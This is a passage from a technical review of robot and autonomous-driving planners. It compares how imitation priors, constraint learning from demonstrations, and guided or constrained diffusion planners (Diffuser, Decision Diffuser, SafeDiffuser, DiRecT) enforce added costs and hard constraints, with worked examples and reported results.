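| Test town | On | 35 of 154 (23%) | 70% | 1.53% |

The new rule required no retraining, and the planner avoided most of the potholes. It still hit 45 across the two towns, as one would expect, since a penalty discourages hitting potholes but doesn't rule it out.

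The added cost also seems to have made the driving worse, although the evidence is weaker. Four of the 20 runs with the cost failed, against none of the 20 without it. If the cost had made no difference, all four failures would fall among the runs with the cost about one time in 19. The car also spent more time in the wrong lane, which fits Rhinehart and colleagues' observation that it drove closer to the centre line and occasionally crossed it.

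As with the robot that has to keep a metre from the centre of its corridor, the penalty moves the plan to where demonstrations are rare. The driving network also computes each step's mean and spread from the earlier positions in the plan, so once the plan drifts toward the centre line, every later forecast depends on unfamiliar inputs. The written cost covers only potholes. Only the prior keeps the plan clear of oncoming cars, and the pothole cost pulls against it. An engineer could add a second cost for crossing the centre line, but that would mean writing down a rule the network has already learned.

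The experiment shows that the method can produce behaviour that no one demonstrated, but 16 successes in 20 runs do not justify Rhinehart and colleagues' conclusion that it can do so safely.

### What the demonstrations supplied

To see what the prior contributes, Rhinehart and colleagues built a comparison planner that learned only how the car moves, using the same laser scans and waypoints. Its objective was a hand-written cost for distance from the goal, closeness to obstacles and acceleration. These results are from the training town, with other traffic on the road:

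| Planner | Successful runs | Red lights run | Time in wrong lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written cost | 64% | 72% | 11.1% |
| Imitation prior, region goal | 84% | 56% | 0.03% |
| Imitation prior, Gaussian mixture | 92% | 6.3% | 0.04% |
| Imitation prior, region goal, light-reactive waypoints | 92% | 2.8% | 0.02% |
| Imitation prior, Gaussian mixture, light-reactive waypoints | 100% | 1.7% | 0.03% |

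The hand-written cost's 72% reflects its lack of a term for traffic lights, and adding one would probably have fixed much of the problem. The planner also could not detect lanes in the laser scan and sometimes drifted into oncoming traffic. The result illustrates how many requirements a designer has to remember, but it doesn't rule out a hand-written cost that handles red lights.

Some of the best variant's caution came from a hand-written rule rather than from demonstrations. The rule deleted waypoints more than five metres away when the light was red, and those within five metres when it was green. Without the rule, the same planner ran 6.3% of red lights, still far fewer than the comparison planner.

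With the same network, the choice of goal likelihood made a large difference. When the endpoint was constrained to lie inside a region, the car ran 56% of red lights. A Gaussian goal likelihood lets the planner stop short of the goal when the prior strongly favours stopping, which a hard constraint does not allow. This may explain part of the difference, but the two goal types also used differently spaced waypoints, so the comparison does not isolate that cause.

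When all the waypoints were on the wrong side of the road, the car spent only 0.34% of its time in the wrong lane in the training town and 3.16% in the test town. It completed all ten runs in the training town and seven of ten in the test town. When Rhinehart and colleagues instead displaced half of the waypoints at random, with a standard deviation of eight metres, the success rate fell to 70% in the training town and 50% in the test town.

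For the wrong-side test, Deep Imitative Models increased the tolerance ε so that the prior could outweigh the goals. The researchers could do this because they knew the goals were wrong. If roadworks had really diverted traffic onto the other side, the same setting would have kept the car from following a correct instruction. Nothing in the formula distinguishes a mistaken instruction from an unusual but correct one, so someone has to decide in advance how far to trust each term.

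### When the road itself is unfamiliar

A low score flagged goals off the road, but those tests used scenes like the ones in the network's training data. In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) examined the score on unfamiliar roads. They trained planners in the same CARLA town and tested them on hills, roundabouts and turns at odd angles, none of which occur there. For each method, they collected 50 scenes that ended in a crash and measured its uncertainty four seconds earlier. The imitative model's own likelihood did not predict the crashes. When a network's inputs are unlike anything in its training data, it can wrongly assign a high density to a bad plan, so the score fails to flag the danger.

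Filos and colleagues train several networks on different random resamples of the demonstrations and compare the networks' scores for each plan. The scores tend to be similar on familiar roads and to differ on unfamiliar ones, so their variance indicates how far to trust a plan. This variance was a useful warning in the crash scenes.

Their planner, robust imitative planning, also uses the disagreement to choose a plan. Suppose three networks give plan A log densities of 10, 2 and 1, and plan B log densities of 7, 6 and 7. A planner with only the first network would pick A. One version of robust imitative planning ranks each plan by its lowest log density, which is 1 for A and 6 for B, so it picks B. Another version uses the average and also picks B.

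| Planner | Odd-angled turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network (Deep Imitative Model) | 74% | 70% | 20% |
| Several networks, highest score | 69% | 75% | 6% |
| Several networks, average score | 84% | 97.5% | 38% |
| Several networks, lowest score | 87% | 87.5% | 42% |

These are the percentages of trials in which the car reached its destination without an infraction, out of 70, 40 and 50 trials. The planner that uses the most optimistic network did no better overall than a single network, so the gains come from averaging the networks' scores or using the lowest one. On the odd-angled turns, the 13-point gap between one network and the lowest-score version is about the size of the reported standard errors, so the evidence is stronger for hills and roundabouts.

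Even the most successful version failed on most roundabouts. An adaptive version asks an expert to take over when the networks disagree too much, then learns from the new demonstrations. It succeeded more often as demonstrations accumulated, but it is prone to forgetting what it learned earlier. It also relies on retraining, which is a slow way to add a rule that an engineer could state in one line.

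The variance measures whether the scene is familiar to the networks, but not whether a plan satisfies a written constraint. A car could check both, and the pothole runs suggest a reason to do so, because a cost can push a plan away from familiar driving even on a familiar road. Filos and colleagues did not test such added costs.

### Recovering a written rule from demonstrations

Deep Imitative Models leave the demonstrators' rules in the network and add new ones outside it. In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) instead try to recover the rules themselves, so that a robot can apply them to other tasks. They reason that if a demonstrator takes a detour, the shorter paths must break some rule.

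In the corridor, a person who prefers the middle passes the oil at an offset of one metre. They would have preferred any offset closer to the centre, so if they chose the best allowed path, all those closer offsets must be forbidden.

A real path has many positions, so a cheaper path that the demonstrator rejected shows only that at least one position on it is unsafe. Chou and colleagues divide the space into cells and give each cell z a value O(z), which is 1 if the cell is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. Each demonstration and each cheaper path then supplies one condition:

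$$\sum_{z \in \text{demonstration}} O(z) = 0, \qquad \sum_{z \in \text{cheaper path}} O(z) \ge 1$$

The algorithm samples lower-cost paths that the robot could physically follow and searches for a map that meets all the conditions. A path that differs from a demonstration at only one position is more informative, because that position must be the unsafe one.

The method assumes that the demonstrator's cost function is known. If it were unknown, the person in the corridor might be walking a metre to the side out of preference. Treating the rule as one more penalty brings back this ambiguity, because a detour could then reflect either the penalty or the demonstrator's other preferences. A constraint kept separate from the cost can be reused in a task with a different cost.

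Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*, relax two of these assumptions. The demonstrator's path need only be better than nearby alternatives, and the learner may be unsure of the cost function's parameters. They use the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, which hold at such a local optimum under standard assumptions. For the person in the corridor, with cost 2y² and an unknown limit y ≥ θ, the conditions include

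$$4y - \lambda = 0, \qquad \lambda(\theta - y) = 0, \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

The number λ measures how strongly the limit opposes the person's preference. At y = 1, the first equation gives λ = 4. Since λ is not zero, the second equation requires θ = 1, so the limit lies exactly where the person walked. A demonstration can locate a limit only if the limit changes what the demonstrator does. Had the person walked down the middle, λ would be zero and we would learn from the path only that the middle was safe.

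One experiment involved a robot arm serving drinks at a bar. From five human demonstrations recorded in virtual reality, Chou and colleagues recovered 15 numbers that described the furniture, how far the arm could tilt a glass, and a region near the customer where large movements might seem aggressive. Solving for them took 17.2 seconds. They then gave the constraints to an ordinary motion planner, which planned new deliveries. The unwritten rule about movements near the customer was now represented as a box whose coordinates an engineer could read or change.

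### What makes a recovered constraint conservative

Many maps can fit the same demonstrations, so the 2018 method counts a cell as guaranteed unsafe only if it is unsafe in every map that fits. To check a cell, the algorithm marks it safe and searches again for a map that fits the demonstrations. If none exists, the cell must be unsafe.

The claim is conservative because the recovered unsafe region lies inside the true one, but a robot that avoids only the recovered region can still enter the rest of the true one. The 2020 method also recovers a region that every consistent constraint marks as safe, and a plan that stays within it is guaranteed to be safe. If that region is too small to contain a plan, the robot can instead avoid only the region known to be unsafe, but then the guarantee no longer applies.

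The guarantee holds only if the designer has chosen the right form for the constraint, such as a union of boxes, and the demonstrations are locally optimal. The bar demonstrations were not locally optimal, but Chou and colleagues still recovered the correct constraints from them. They acknowledge that their proof does not cover such demonstrations.

Checking the constraint can also be slow. In an example where an arm had to keep a heavy object away from glassware, the planner checked each candidate position by solving a small optimisation problem. Each check took 0.073 seconds on average, but one complete plan took two minutes and another took six.

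### What demonstrations cannot identify

Some parts of a constraint remain unknown no matter how many demonstrations people give. Chou and colleagues illustrate this with a five-by-five grid containing a U-shaped forbidden area. Such a grid has about 33.6 million possible maps. The safe paths from four demonstrations narrow these to 256, and the lower-cost paths that the demonstrators rejected narrow them to three. More demonstrations cannot distinguish these three, because no task has a lower-cost path that crosses just one of the two uncertain cells.

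The interior of a forbidden area is hard to learn for a related reason. To establish that a position is unsafe, the method needs a lower-cost path that passes through it and is safe just before and just after. If the robot can move at most 10 centimetres per step, such a path can exist only for positions within 10 centimetres of the edge, or only for the edge itself if paths are continuous. The method can fill in the rest by assuming a shape. If it assumes the area is a rectangle, the edges determine the interior, but the result is reliable only if the area really is a rectangle.

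When the demonstrator's preferences are uncertain, the method may not recover even the edges of an obstacle. In one example, Chou and colleagues allowed the two weights in the cost function to be negative. The data then fitted a demonstrator who wanted to take the longest possible path and faced no obstacle, so the method recovered nothing. A different cost function with 20 unknown weights did not cause this problem, because all the weights had to be positive and every version penalised longer paths.

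*Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, by Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), uses a probability distribution over the constraints that fit the demonstrations and requires the plan to be safe with a chosen probability. Requiring the plan to obey every constraint that fits would often leave no feasible plan, especially in a cluttered home where nobody has demonstrated how to avoid every object.

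Suppose people have walked around the front of a crate but never behind it, and its back edge is equally likely to lie anywhere from one to three metres behind the front. A guaranteed-safe plan must pass at least three metres behind the front, while a plan with a 95% chance of being safe can pass at 2.9 metres. If something blocks the way beyond 2.95 metres, only the second plan is possible. The robot updates the distribution as it moves and senses more of the crate, then replans. The 95% figure depends on the initial distribution, so it will be wrong if the robot starts with a poor guess about typical crates.

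### A learned constraint for driving

Traffic is harder to describe with a few boxes, because whether a position is safe depends on where everyone else will be. Saeidi Mobarakeh, Khamidehi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Soft Driving Constraints from Vectorized Scene Embeddings while Imitating Expert Trajectories*, give the constraint its own network but don't recover a written rule. Their planner generates several candidate trajectories. One network scores each trajectory τ by its similarity to expert driving, r(τ), and another gives it a constraint value c(τ) between 0 and 1. The probability of choosing τ is proportional to

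$$c(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)}$$

Engineers chose what counts as a violation. During training, a candidate trajectory gets the label 0 if it collides, goes off the map, or leaves the car stuck when it could safely move. The candidate closest to the expert's trajectory gets the label 1, and other acceptable candidates get no label. The rules are explicit in the training labels, and the network learns to predict when a trajectory will break them. Adding a fourth rule would require labelling examples and retraining the network.

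On recorded traffic at intersections, 29.6% of scenarios ended in a collision without the constraint network, compared with 22.9% with a collision constraint alone. With all three constraints, the rate was 24.6%, but the car made slightly more progress and reached its goal more often. On congested highways, all three constraints reduced the collision rate from 36.9% to 27.1%. These figures are averages over five training runs.

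Every version still collided in more than a fifth of the scenarios. The constraint value weights candidates but does not exclude any, so a trajectory with c = 0.01 is still more likely to be chosen than one with c = 1 if its expert-similarity score is more than 4.6 points higher. Because the value is separate, engineers can inspect it, and they could turn it into a hard rule by rejecting every candidate below a threshold. The planner could then report that all of its candidates had failed, but that report would be only as reliable as the network's predictions.

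## Diffuser: steering a trajectory generator with a reward gradient

Deep Imitative Models can compute the density of any plan, so their planner searches for one with a high score. A diffusion planner replaces that search with a network that turns random numbers into a plan resembling the demonstrations. An engineer can add a requirement by adjusting the plan while the network generates it. *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner, Du and colleagues, 2022) introduced a planner of this kind called Diffuser. Many later systems build on it, according to the survey *Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2025).

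### From noise to a plan

Diffuser stores each recorded trajectory τ⁰ as a table with one column per time step, containing the robot's state and action. During training, a program adds Gaussian noise ε to the whole table, at a randomly chosen level i from 1 to N. At level N, almost nothing of the original remains. The network receives the noisy table τⁱ and learns to predict the noise by minimising

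$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(\tau^i, i)\|^2\,\right]$$

Predicting the noise requires knowing what demonstrations look like. In the corridor, the demonstrators' offsets from the centre line had a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. If the program adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 metre and the noisy offset is 1 metre, the clean offset that produced it averages only 0.2 metres, because most demonstrators stayed near the middle. A network that has learned this has learned the prior as a direction in which to correct a plan, and it doesn't directly supply a density.

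To make a plan, Diffuser fills a table with random numbers and runs the network N times (100 for stacking blocks). Each pass gives a normal distribution over slightly cleaner tables, with mean μ and covariance Σ, and Diffuser draws the next table from it. It refines all the time steps together, so the start of the plan can depend on its end. Each pass makes only neighbouring columns fit together, but repeated passes make the whole plan coherent. Janner and colleagues trained one model only on straight-line paths, and it joined pieces of them into V-shaped ones.

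### The guided step

An engineer who wants more than imitation writes a reward J(τ) for the whole plan, or trains a network to predict one. The aim is then to sample plans from

$$\tilde p(\tau) \propto p(\tau)\, e^{J(\tau)}$$

Taking logarithms gives the log prior plus a reward, as in Deep Imitative Models. Diffuser samples from this distribution, whereas Deep Imitative Models searches for its peak.

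Sampling from the product exactly is intractable, so Diffuser adjusts each denoising pass. Without guidance, the log density of the next table τ is −½(τ − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(τ − μ), plus a constant. Multiplying the density by the exponential of the reward adds J(τ). If J is smooth, a straight line approximates it near μ, with slope g = ∇J(μ). Completing the square then gives

$$-\tfrac12(\tau-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\tau-\mu) + g^\top(\tau-\mu) = -\tfrac12(\tau-\mu-\Sigma g)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\tau-\mu-\Sigma g) + \text{const}$$

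This is also a normal distribution with covariance Σ, but its mean is μ + Σg instead of μ. Diffuser therefore takes its ordinary step and shifts the mean by αΣg, where the designer chooses the guide scale α. A second requirement adds a second gradient, and neither requirement involves changing the diffusion model.

In the oil spill example, the penalty is 18(1 − y)² for offsets below one metre. If a pass predicts an offset of 0.2 metres with a standard deviation of 0.1, the gradient is 2 × 18 × 0.8 = 28.8 and the variance is 0.01, so with α = 1 the mean moves by 0.29 metres to 0.49. Multiplying the two densities exactly would have put the mean at 0.41. The linear approximation overshoots because it holds the gradient fixed, while the penalty flattens as the robot nears one metre. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the guided mean is 1.35 metres and the exact one is 0.67. Later passes may correct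 such a jump if the table still resembles the network's training data.

### Overwriting the start and the goal

Diffuser imposes some requirements without a gradient. Every plan must begin where the robot is, so after each pass the program writes the robot's current state into the first column. It can fix the destination the same way, by overwriting the last column. This is called inpainting because the network fills in the rest of the table around the fixed entries, as an image model fills in missing parts of a picture.

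Janner and colleagues tested this in simulated mazes, scored so that 100 matches a reference expert. Diffuser averaged 119.5 with a fixed goal and 129.4 when the goal changed between episodes, using the same trained model. Implicit Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method that learns from recorded data, averaged 47.0 with the fixed goal, and a version of it adapted to changing goals averaged 16.9.

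The constraint holds exactly, but only for the entries the program overwrites. In the corridor, an engineer could set the offset to 1.0 in the column where the robot passes the oil. The column before it, a tenth of a second earlier, might contain 0.3, which would require the robot to move sideways at seven metres per second. Only the patterns of typical motion the network has learned discourage such a jump. The maze plans likewise avoid walls because the demonstrations did, so a wall built after training would need its own cost term. Overwriting also requires a specific value, so it can impose y = 1 at a chosen moment but can't impose y ≥ 1 and let the planner choose the offset.

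### One model, three block-stacking tasks

The clearest test of adding objectives after training used a simulated robot arm and four blocks. Janner and colleagues trained one diffusion model on 10,000 demonstrations from an automatic planner and used it for three tasks. In unconditional stacking, the arm builds the tallest tower it can. In conditional stacking, it stacks the blocks in a specified order. In rearrangement, it moves the blocks to match reference positions in a new arrangement. They compared Diffuser with BCQ and CQL, two methods that learn from recorded data how much reward each action will eventually bring.

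| Task | BCQ | CQL | Diffuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional stacking | 0.0 | 24.4 | 58.7 |
| Conditional stacking | 0.0 | 0.0 | 45.6 |
| Rearrangement | 0.0 | 0.0 | 58.9 |
| Average | 0.0 | 8.1 | 54.4 |

A score of 100 means a perfectly executed stack, and 0 means the performance of a random policy. The two older methods scored 0 on tasks with a specified arrangement, so they did no better than chance. They are weak baselines for these tasks, and Diffuser was still far from perfect.

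Diffuser's score of 58.7 on unconditional stacking measures imitation, because the model sampled from its prior without guidance. The other two tasks used the same network with a different perturbation function, which is Janner and colleagues' name for the factor that multiplies the prior. This function consisted of a classifier that recognises whether block A is on top of block B and a written formula that penalises plans in which the arm isn't touching block A during the first 64 of the 128 time steps.

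The contact formula is fully explicit, but the classifier is another network that Janner and colleagues trained on the demonstrations. A requirement unrelated to stacking would need a new formula or classifier, though the diffusion model could stay unchanged.

### Decision Diffuser: constraints as inputs

Ajay, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Is Conditional Generative Modeling all you need for Decision-Making?*, moved the constraints into the network. Their planner, Decision Diffuser, takes a constraint as an input code y with one slot for each constraint in the training data. Every demonstration carries the code of a constraint it satisfies. The training program blanks the code a quarter of the time, so the network learns to predict noise with and without it. The difference between the two predictions then points from ordinary plans toward plans that satisfy the constraint. To impose several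 constraints at once, the planner adds up their differences:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x,\varnothing) + \omega \sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\epsilon_\theta(x, y^i) - \epsilon_\theta(x,\varnothing)\big)$$

Here x is the noisy sequence of states, ∅ is the blank code and ω is a weight, between 1.2 and 1.8 in the experiments. The sum follows from Bayes' rule if the constraints are conditionally independent given x. A second network predicts the action that leads from each planned state to the next.

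In the simplest test, a robot had to finish inside a circle of radius 1, outside a circle of radius 0.7, or both. No training example was labeled with both constraints. Decision Diffuser satisfied either constraint alone in every trial and both together in 91.3% of trials. The independence assumption may account for part of the gap, because when the final position is uncertain, knowing that it is outside the small circle makes it less likely to be inside the large one.

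In the four-block tasks, each constraint required one block to be higher than another. Decision Diffuser succeeded in 58.0% of stacking trials and 62.7% of rearrangement trials with one constraint, and in 60.3% and 67.2% with several. Combining constraints did not measurably reduce success, given standard errors of about three points. But a tower of four blocks always satisfies six such height relations, regardless of which ones its label names, so the stacking test combined labels in new ways without requiring new towers. Rearrangement is harder because its target can be two separate towers.

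Ajay and colleagues also combined two gaits on a four-legged robot. The robot switched between them, and a classifier assigned about 60% of the time steps to one gait and 38.5% to the other. The planner can also steer away from a constraint by subtracting its difference, but it cannot express "either this or that" because it gives no explicit density for each constraint.

All of these combinations use codes from training. The code has no slot for the oil spill, and an engineer cannot add one without labelled demonstrations and retraining. Even with two gaits from training, the robot produced no recognisable gait when Ajay and colleagues entered both codes as a single input instead of adding the two differences. When no plan could satisfy all the constraints together, the planner produced incoherent behaviour and did not report that the problem was infeasible.

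### Why a guided plan can still break the rule

Diffuser can accept a requirement that Decision Diffuser cannot, but its gradient does not guarantee that the plan will meet it. One reason is that the planner computes the gradient while the plan is still noisy. The exact guide for a noisy table τⁱ would be

$$\log \mathbb{E}\left[\,e^{J(\tau^0)} \mid \tau^i\,\right]$$

which averages over all the clean plans that the noisy one might become. Diffuser uses the reward at the single predicted mean. In the earlier example of the pillar that demonstrators pass on either side, that mean may run through the pillar early in the process, although hardly any finished plan would. A collision penalty then pushes against a crash that was unlikely to happen.

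In *Inference-Time Policy Steering through Human Interactions*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of such errors on a diffusion policy, which generates a short sequence of actions from the robot's recent observations. They left its weights unchanged. In a simulated maze, people sketched paths, some of them through walls. Compared with no steering, guided diffusion cut the average distance between the generated paths and the sketches from 0.28 to 0.18, but raised the share of paths that collided from 1% to 6%.

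In a toy example, the guided samples resembled the sum of the prior and the objective when they should have resembled the product. Unlike a product, a sum can be high where the prior is close to zero. Wang and colleagues addressed this with stochastic sampling, which repeats the guided pass several times at each noise level. With four repetitions, the average distance fell to 0.12 and the collision rate returned to 1%, but sampling required about four times as many network evaluations.

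The guide scale is also hard to set, because it is a weight with no natural value. Janner and colleagues used α = 0.1 for most tasks but 0.0001 for one simulated hopping robot. Du and Song, whose steering method is described below, explain that when the scale is too high, the gradient pulls the noisy plan away from anything in the training data, so the network's next prediction is wrong and the errors compound.

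The requirement can also conflict with the prior. In the results below, Wang and colleagues measure following the user's wishes separately from completing a skill, whether or not the user wanted that skill.

| Test | Steering | Followed the user | Completed a skill | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated blocks | Pick the closest of several samples | 33% | 100% | 33% |
| Simulated blocks | Guidance throughout | 86% | 15% | 15% |
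| Simulated blocks | Guidance in the first half only | 83% | 84% | 67% |
| Real toy kitchen | None | 38% | 90% | 34% |
| Real toy kitchen | Weak guidance | 37% | 82% | 32% |
| Real toy kitchen | Stochastic sampling | 71% | 73% | 55% |
| Real toy kitchen | Person pushes the arm | 89% | 37% | 30% |

In the block test, when guidance was applied in every denoising pass, the arm reached for the right block but then usually failed to pick or place it. When guidance stopped halfway through the passes, the network restored the straight, precise movements of its demonstrations, and the arm still reached for the right block in nearly as many trials. This works for choosing between blocks because the early passes settle that choice. It would work less well for a precise distance limit, because the unguided passes could shift the path by a few centimetres and break the limit.

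The kitchen trials give the most direct measure of the downside of steering a real robot. Stochastic sampling raised the share of trials in which the robot successfully did what the user wanted from 34% to 55%, but it also raised the failure rate from 10% to 27%. Whether the gain justifies the extra failures depends on the requirement. A person who wanted the other bowl may accept more failures, but for a safety rule, 71% compliance would be poor even if every skill succeeded.

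With a learned reward, the planner may also find plans that the reward network scores highly by mistake. Ajay and colleagues argue that networks trained on recorded data often overrate unfamiliar actions, and that guidance then leads the planner toward them. As evidence, they report that on a simulated hopping robot, the version with rewards as inputs beat reward-guided Diffuser on two of three datasets. But they list Diffuser's score on one of those datasets as 58.5, while Janner and colleagues report 74.3. With Janner and colleagues' figures, reward-guided Diffuser does better on two of the three.

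A different experiment matches this worry more closely. When Janner and colleagues used Diffuser only to predict motion and gave those predictions to a conventional optimiser, the result was no better than random. They had warned that strong optimisers exploit errors in learned models, but this experiment tested a model of motion, not a reward.

### Steering robots that are already trained

Since 2025, work on steering has mostly used large policies trained by others, including flow policies, which turn noise into an action by following a learned velocity field. *DynaGuide* (Du and Song, 2025) lets the user specify an objective with pictures of wanted and unwanted outcomes. A separate network predicts the scene after a candidate action, and guidance adjusts the action so that the predicted scene is closer to the wanted pictures and further from the unwanted ones. Because the network has to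 make predictions from partly denoised actions, Du and Song trained it on actions with added noise.

Du and Song tested explicit against implicit goals by comparing DynaGuide with a policy trained to take a picture of the goal as input. On a simulated desk with drawers, switches and a cabinet, the trained policy was nearly perfect when the pictures matched its training data, while DynaGuide averaged 70% success. They then used pictures in which the target part was in the right position but everything else, including the robot, was placed at random. The trained policy fell below 10%, and DynaGuide did 5.4 times as well on average. A built-in goal works better for requests the designers anticipated but degrades more than an external one when the request is unusual.

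The base policy's training data still limits what guidance can achieve. DynaGuide turned on a switch in 40% of trials after Du and Song removed 99% of the demonstrations of that behaviour. On a real arm whose policy had learned only to arrange cups, it doubled the number of times the arm touched a computer mouse, but the arm still went to the cup more often. Steering away from an unwanted behaviour was easier, and DynaGuide did so almost perfectly in simulation, where the policy had learned many other behaviours.

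Choosing among finished samples avoids the distortions of guidance. *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement* (2026) does this on a robot arm, sampling five candidate action sequences and keeping the one that best matches a path drawn in advance by a vision-language model. In the block test, choosing among samples had a 100% completion rate because every candidate is something the policy would have done anyway. Its rate of following the user was 33% because the wanted behaviour may not be among the samples. *Towards Deploying VLA without Fine-Tuning* (2025) notes that such methods assume the policy can already produce suitable actions and only has trouble selecting them.

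Some recent systems combine sampling and guidance. *Inference-time Policy Steering via Vision and Touch* (2026) selects a general behaviour by sampling, then uses touch-based guidance to adjust the contact forces. On three real tasks, it improved overall success by 51% over the unsteered policy. With *PriGo* (2026), another guidance method, a robot finished its tasks in 2.56 minutes on average, compared with 2.85 without guidance. These gains are consistent with the losses in the kitchen because the added objective here was to do the task well, which was also the aim of the demonstrations, whereas the kitchen users asked for a skill other than the one the policy had sampled.

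The source of the added objective matters for the same reason. *Steering Diffusion Policies with Value-Guided Denoising* (Ye) takes the gradient from a value function learned by reinforcement learning. *PPGuide* (Wang, Jha and colleagues, 2026) uses a classifier trained on the policy's own successes and failures. *VLS* (2026) argues against guidance from a learned critic because it can shift the whole policy toward whatever the critic scores highly, when only the new constraint should change what the robot does. A hand-written cost for the oil spill at least doesn't change the policy where there is no oil.

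The time a planner takes to generate actions limits how soon a new requirement can take effect. Decision Diffuser initially took 1.26 seconds per action, and reusing its previous plan cut this to 0.21 seconds with little loss in performance. *PriGo* generates 77 actions per second, but in batches of 16, so it can respond to something new only about five times a second. Policies that generate an action in a single pass are faster but have no intermediate passes to guide. *Safe Real-Time Policy Steering via Noise-Space Trajectory Optimization for One-Step Generative Policies* (2026) optimises the noise instead, much as Deep Imitative Models searched over their random numbers.

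Jiang, Wang and colleagues address both the delay and the approximation in *Guided Streaming Stochastic Interpolant Policy*. They derive a guidance term that in theory guarantees samples from the intended distribution. This would remove the errors that come from judging a noisy plan, but the intended distribution can include plans that break the rule. In the corridor, a perfect sampler using the prior and the penalty 18(1 − y)² would still place about 63% of its plans less than a metre from the centre line. Raising the weight from 18 to 198 would reduce that to about 26%. Excluding all such plans requires a sampler that enforces the limit directly.

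## Enforcing hard constraints while a diffusion planner generates its plan

Several methods enforce hard constraints while the network is still removing noise from the plan. They do not change the network's weights, so an engineer can write a new constraint for each run.

The three methods apply the constraint to different things. SafeDiffuser restricts how the noisy plan may change from one denoising step to the next. Projected diffusion requires the noisy plan itself to satisfy the constraint. DiRecT applies the constraint to the network's prediction of the finished plan.

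### A barrier condition on each denoising step

SafeDiffuser borrows the control barrier function from control engineering. This is a function h of the robot's state that is nonnegative in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. To keep h ≥ 0, a controller chooses only actions for which

$$\frac{dh}{dt} + \alpha(h) \ge 0$$

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, so the robot must approach the edge of the safe set more and more slowly.

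For the oil spill in the corridor, h can be y − 1. If α(h) = 2h, with time in seconds, a robot half a metre from the oil can approach it at up to 1 metre per second. At five centimetres the limit is 0.1 metres per second, and at the edge it is zero. A robot already in the oil has a negative h, so the condition forces it to move out. This choice of h assumes the robot can change its sideways speed instantly. If the robot needs time to brake, h must also depend on its speed.

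SafeDiffuser, by Wei Xiao and colleagues, treats denoising as the process to be controlled, with the whole noisy plan as the state and denoising steps as time. At each step, a small optimisation adjusts the network's update just enough to satisfy the barrier condition. *DiRecT* (Giaretta, Li and Azizan, 2026) explains that this allows the plan to violate the constraint early in denoising, while the method still aims for a feasible plan at the end.

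With a linear α, the condition for one denoising step becomes h_new ≥ (1 − κ)h_old, where the designer picks κ between 0 and 1. Suppose the random starting table puts the robot at an offset of −1 metre, so h = −2. With κ = 0.2, h must rise to at least −1.6 after one step and −1.28 after two. After 20 steps h can still be as low as −0.023, so the plan may end about two centimetres inside the oil. A larger κ narrows this gap but overrides the network earlier. Giaretta and colleagues note that it can take careful tuning to leave the network free early on and still reliably end with a feasible plan.

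### Projecting every noisy plan

At κ = 1, the barrier condition demands a feasible plan after every step. Projected diffusion, a method by Jacob Christopher, Stephen Baek and Ferdinando Fioretto, imposes that demand directly. After each denoising step, it replaces the noisy plan x̄ with the nearest one in the set S of feasible plans:

$$x = \arg\min_{x' \in S} \|x' - \bar{x}\|^2$$

Giaretta and colleagues object that only the finished plan needs to satisfy the constraint, not the noisy plans that precede it. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 metre at every position and the positions are a tenth of a second apart. Noise alone then typically separates neighbouring positions by about 1.4 metres, a speed of 14 metres per second, so almost no plan this noisy obeys a limit of 1 metre per second. Projection would smooth away most of the noise, but the network was trained only on jagged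 plans at this stage.

Projection can also miss a violation. In the same corridor, a noisy offset of 1 metre satisfies y ≥ 1, so projection leaves it unchanged, although the corresponding clean offset averages only 0.2 metres.

Another option is to project the plan onto the feasible set only once, after the network has finished generating it. The result satisfies the constraints, but it may be very different from any plan the network would have generated.

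### DiRecT: constraining the predicted plan

DiRecT starts each step with an ordinary denoising update, which gives a noisy plan x̄. From x̄, the network predicts the finished plan x̃, which it can do because estimating the noise in a plan also gives an estimate of the plan without it. A solver then looks for a feasible plan close to this prediction:

$$\hat{x}^* = \arg\min_{\hat{x} \in S} \; \lambda C(\hat{x}) + \frac{a^2}{2 g^2 \Delta t}\,\|\hat{x} - \tilde{x}\|^2$$

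C is an optional cost, such as path length, and λ is its weight. The number a is the factor by which the noising process has scaled down the clean plan, and g²Δt is the variance of the noise in this denoising step. DiRecT then shifts the noisy plan by the change the solver made to the prediction:

$$x = \bar{x} + a\,(\hat{x}^* - \tilde{x})$$

and continues denoising from there. At the last step it skips the shift and returns x̂* itself.

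Giaretta and colleagues derive this procedure from a control problem in which a steering force acts on the denoising process. The force must make the finished plan always feasible while minimising the plan's cost plus the total squared force. Minimising the squared force keeps the steered process as close as possible to the original, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The exact problem is intractable, so DiRecT optimises only one step ahead and evaluates the predicted average of the finished plan.

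That average can cause errors in DiRecT, as it did in guidance. If some demonstrators pass a pillar on the left and others on the right, the solver may push the plan to one side before the network's predictions favor either. In the maze and robot-arm experiments, Giaretta and colleagues ran the solver only in the second half of denoising, when the predictions are more definite.

The shift is also approximate. For the same noisy offset of 1 metre, with a = 1, the network predicts a clean offset of 0.2. With no added cost, the solver moves this to 1, so DiRecT shifts the noisy offset by 0.8 to 1.8. The network's next prediction at that noise level would still be only 0.36, because it removes most of the offset as noise. Later, when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, the same shift would move the prediction by 0.77. Late corrections therefore largely determine where the plan ends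 up.

### What the feasibility proposition covers

Giaretta and colleagues prove that the returned plan satisfies the constraints if the last subproblem has a feasible solution and the algorithm finds it. This follows directly, because the returned plan is that solution. The proof doesn't use the earlier steps, so projecting only once, at the end, gives the same guarantee. The earlier corrections can still make the last subproblem easier to solve and keep the plan closer to what the network would produce.

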